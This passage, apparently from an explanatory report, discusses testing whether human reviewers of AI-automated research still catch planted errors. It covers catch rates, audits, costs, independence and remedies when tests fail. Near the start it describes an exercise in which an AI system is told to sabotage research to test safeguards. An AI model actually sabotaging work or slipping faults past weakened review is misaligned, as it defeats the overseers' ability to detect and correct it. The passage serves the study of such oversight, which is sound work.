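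*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes a related exercise, in which an organisation tells an AI system to sabotage its research and checks whether the existing safeguards catch the sabotage. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this mainly tests automated safeguards. To test people, the organisation has to record what human reviewers notice before they see any AI reviewer's findings.

Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors in spring and 30 of 50 in autumn. The share they miss has doubled, from 20% to 40%. If their underlying detection rate had not changed, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. With ten errors in each round, a fall from eight to six would be only weak evidence of a change.

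To tell whether a lower catch rate means that reviewers understand less, the organiser also needs to know how often they reject sound work. The figures below are invented.

| | Planted errors caught | Sound work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | 80% | 10% |
| Autumn, if reviewers approve more readily | 60% | 4% |
| Autumn, if reviewers can no longer tell good from bad as well | 60% | 25% |

In the second row, reviewers tell good work from bad about as well as before, but demand less before approving it. They may be under pressure to finish, or may have come to trust the AI system. In the third row, they have become worse at telling good work from bad. They may have lost skill through relying on AI, or the work may now require knowledge they don't have.

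The errors might also have become harder to spot. To check this, the organiser can plant some errors of the same type and difficulty in every round. If reviewers still catch those but miss the new ones, the new errors are probably harder. The organiser can also give reviewers a second look at similar errors with no time limit. Reviewers who still miss them probably lack the knowledge to find them, while the rest were short of time.

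A steady catch rate can be misleading too, because reviewers may learn to recognise the organiser's style of error while missing the AI system's own. Including the system's real failures helps, as it does in a trial of evaluators. When a real fault is found later, the organiser should also trace it back to its review, although the fault may already have done its damage.

### Objections

Both tests need some of the same scarce experts whose work they check. Auditors must know about as much as specialists in the subject. At about 45 hours per audit, the proposed pilot would take roughly 1,000 hours of their time, half of the 2,000 hours a year available in the earlier staffing example. The developer's staff would spend only about 150 hours.

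Audits are easier to justify because the sample doesn't have to grow with the volume of work. A company that doubles its output needs twice as many reviews but no more audits to detect the same failure rate. Because the audits are random, they also give staff a reason to understand the work that isn't audited. This reasoning is persuasive when applied to a few leading AI developers, but Bodkin and colleagues accept that audits may be hard to extend to everyone else who automates AI research.

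Independence is a harder problem than the number of hours. Like the firms that supply expert evaluators, the few organisations that can do such audits depend on a handful of developers. The auditors need them for access and sometimes for income. Bodkin and colleagues consider audits a strong protection when they are mandatory and the developer can't choose the auditor. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand.

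Another objection is that a person can explain work well and still miss its faults. The audit rules allow such a person to pass. In a second fictional case, an engineer repeats a test after a strange result, discards the first run without a good reason, and admits this when asked. The engineer passes with advice to be more rigorous, because the auditors are grading understanding, not the quality of the research, so a pass can't show that the work is sound. Planted errors partly address this by testing whether reviewers notice faults, and they also let a reviewer who is bad at explaining show skill.

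Pausing work causes delays, which are especially hard to accept for a company that fears its competitors will not pause. The pause covers only the affected work and whatever depends on it, but many projects may depend on one widely used tool. Managers who want to avoid a pause also have a reason to press for a lenient grade. On the other hand, a fault that reaches a trained model can force the company to retrain it, and may never be found. A pause seems justified when the work affects safety or many other systems. For minor internal tools, a deadline is probably enough.

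Bodkin and colleagues argue that people still need to understand the code even if AI reviewers are better at finding bugs, because nobody has yet shown AI review to be safe enough on its own. An AI reviewer can't guarantee that code is correct the way a proof checker can guarantee a proof nobody has read.

### When a test fails

The first step is to hold the affected work and check what the same people approved recently. Suppose a reviewer checked a batch of 200 changes, and 5% of them, or ten, had a serious flaw. If the reviewer catches 60% of such flaws, about four got through. Another reviewer should recheck the approved changes, starting with those that could do the most harm.

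The organiser should then find the cause, because different causes need different remedies.

| What the tests show | What to do |
|---|---|
| Reviewers find the errors when they have more time | Limit how much each person may approve |
| Other specialists find the errors, but these reviewers don't | Train the reviewers or reassign the work |
| Reviewers find the errors but can't explain the work | Have someone who understands the design join the team |
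| No available expert finds the errors or can explain the work | Simplify the work, find an automatic check or don't use it |

A limit on approvals works much like STOC's limit on papers. If careful review takes an hour per 300 lines and an engineer has ten hours a week for it, they should approve at most 3,000 lines a week. Any more code has to wait, however fast the AI system produces it.

Sometimes nobody understands the work, either because the person who did has left or because nobody ever did. An infrastructure manager at OpenAI told Every that when colleagues' AI-built tools fail, her team inherits them because "Nobody owns it anymore except us". When an expert on an important system leaves, Bodkin and colleagues suggest giving the successors about two months to show that they understand the work before they may continue to build on it.

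Failing the test should not count against individuals in performance reviews, or people will hide what they don't know. The team should then take a test with new questions and errors, since repeating the old one would mainly test memory. If the team fails again, the organiser should stop counting its approval as a safeguard and block any release that depends on that approval.
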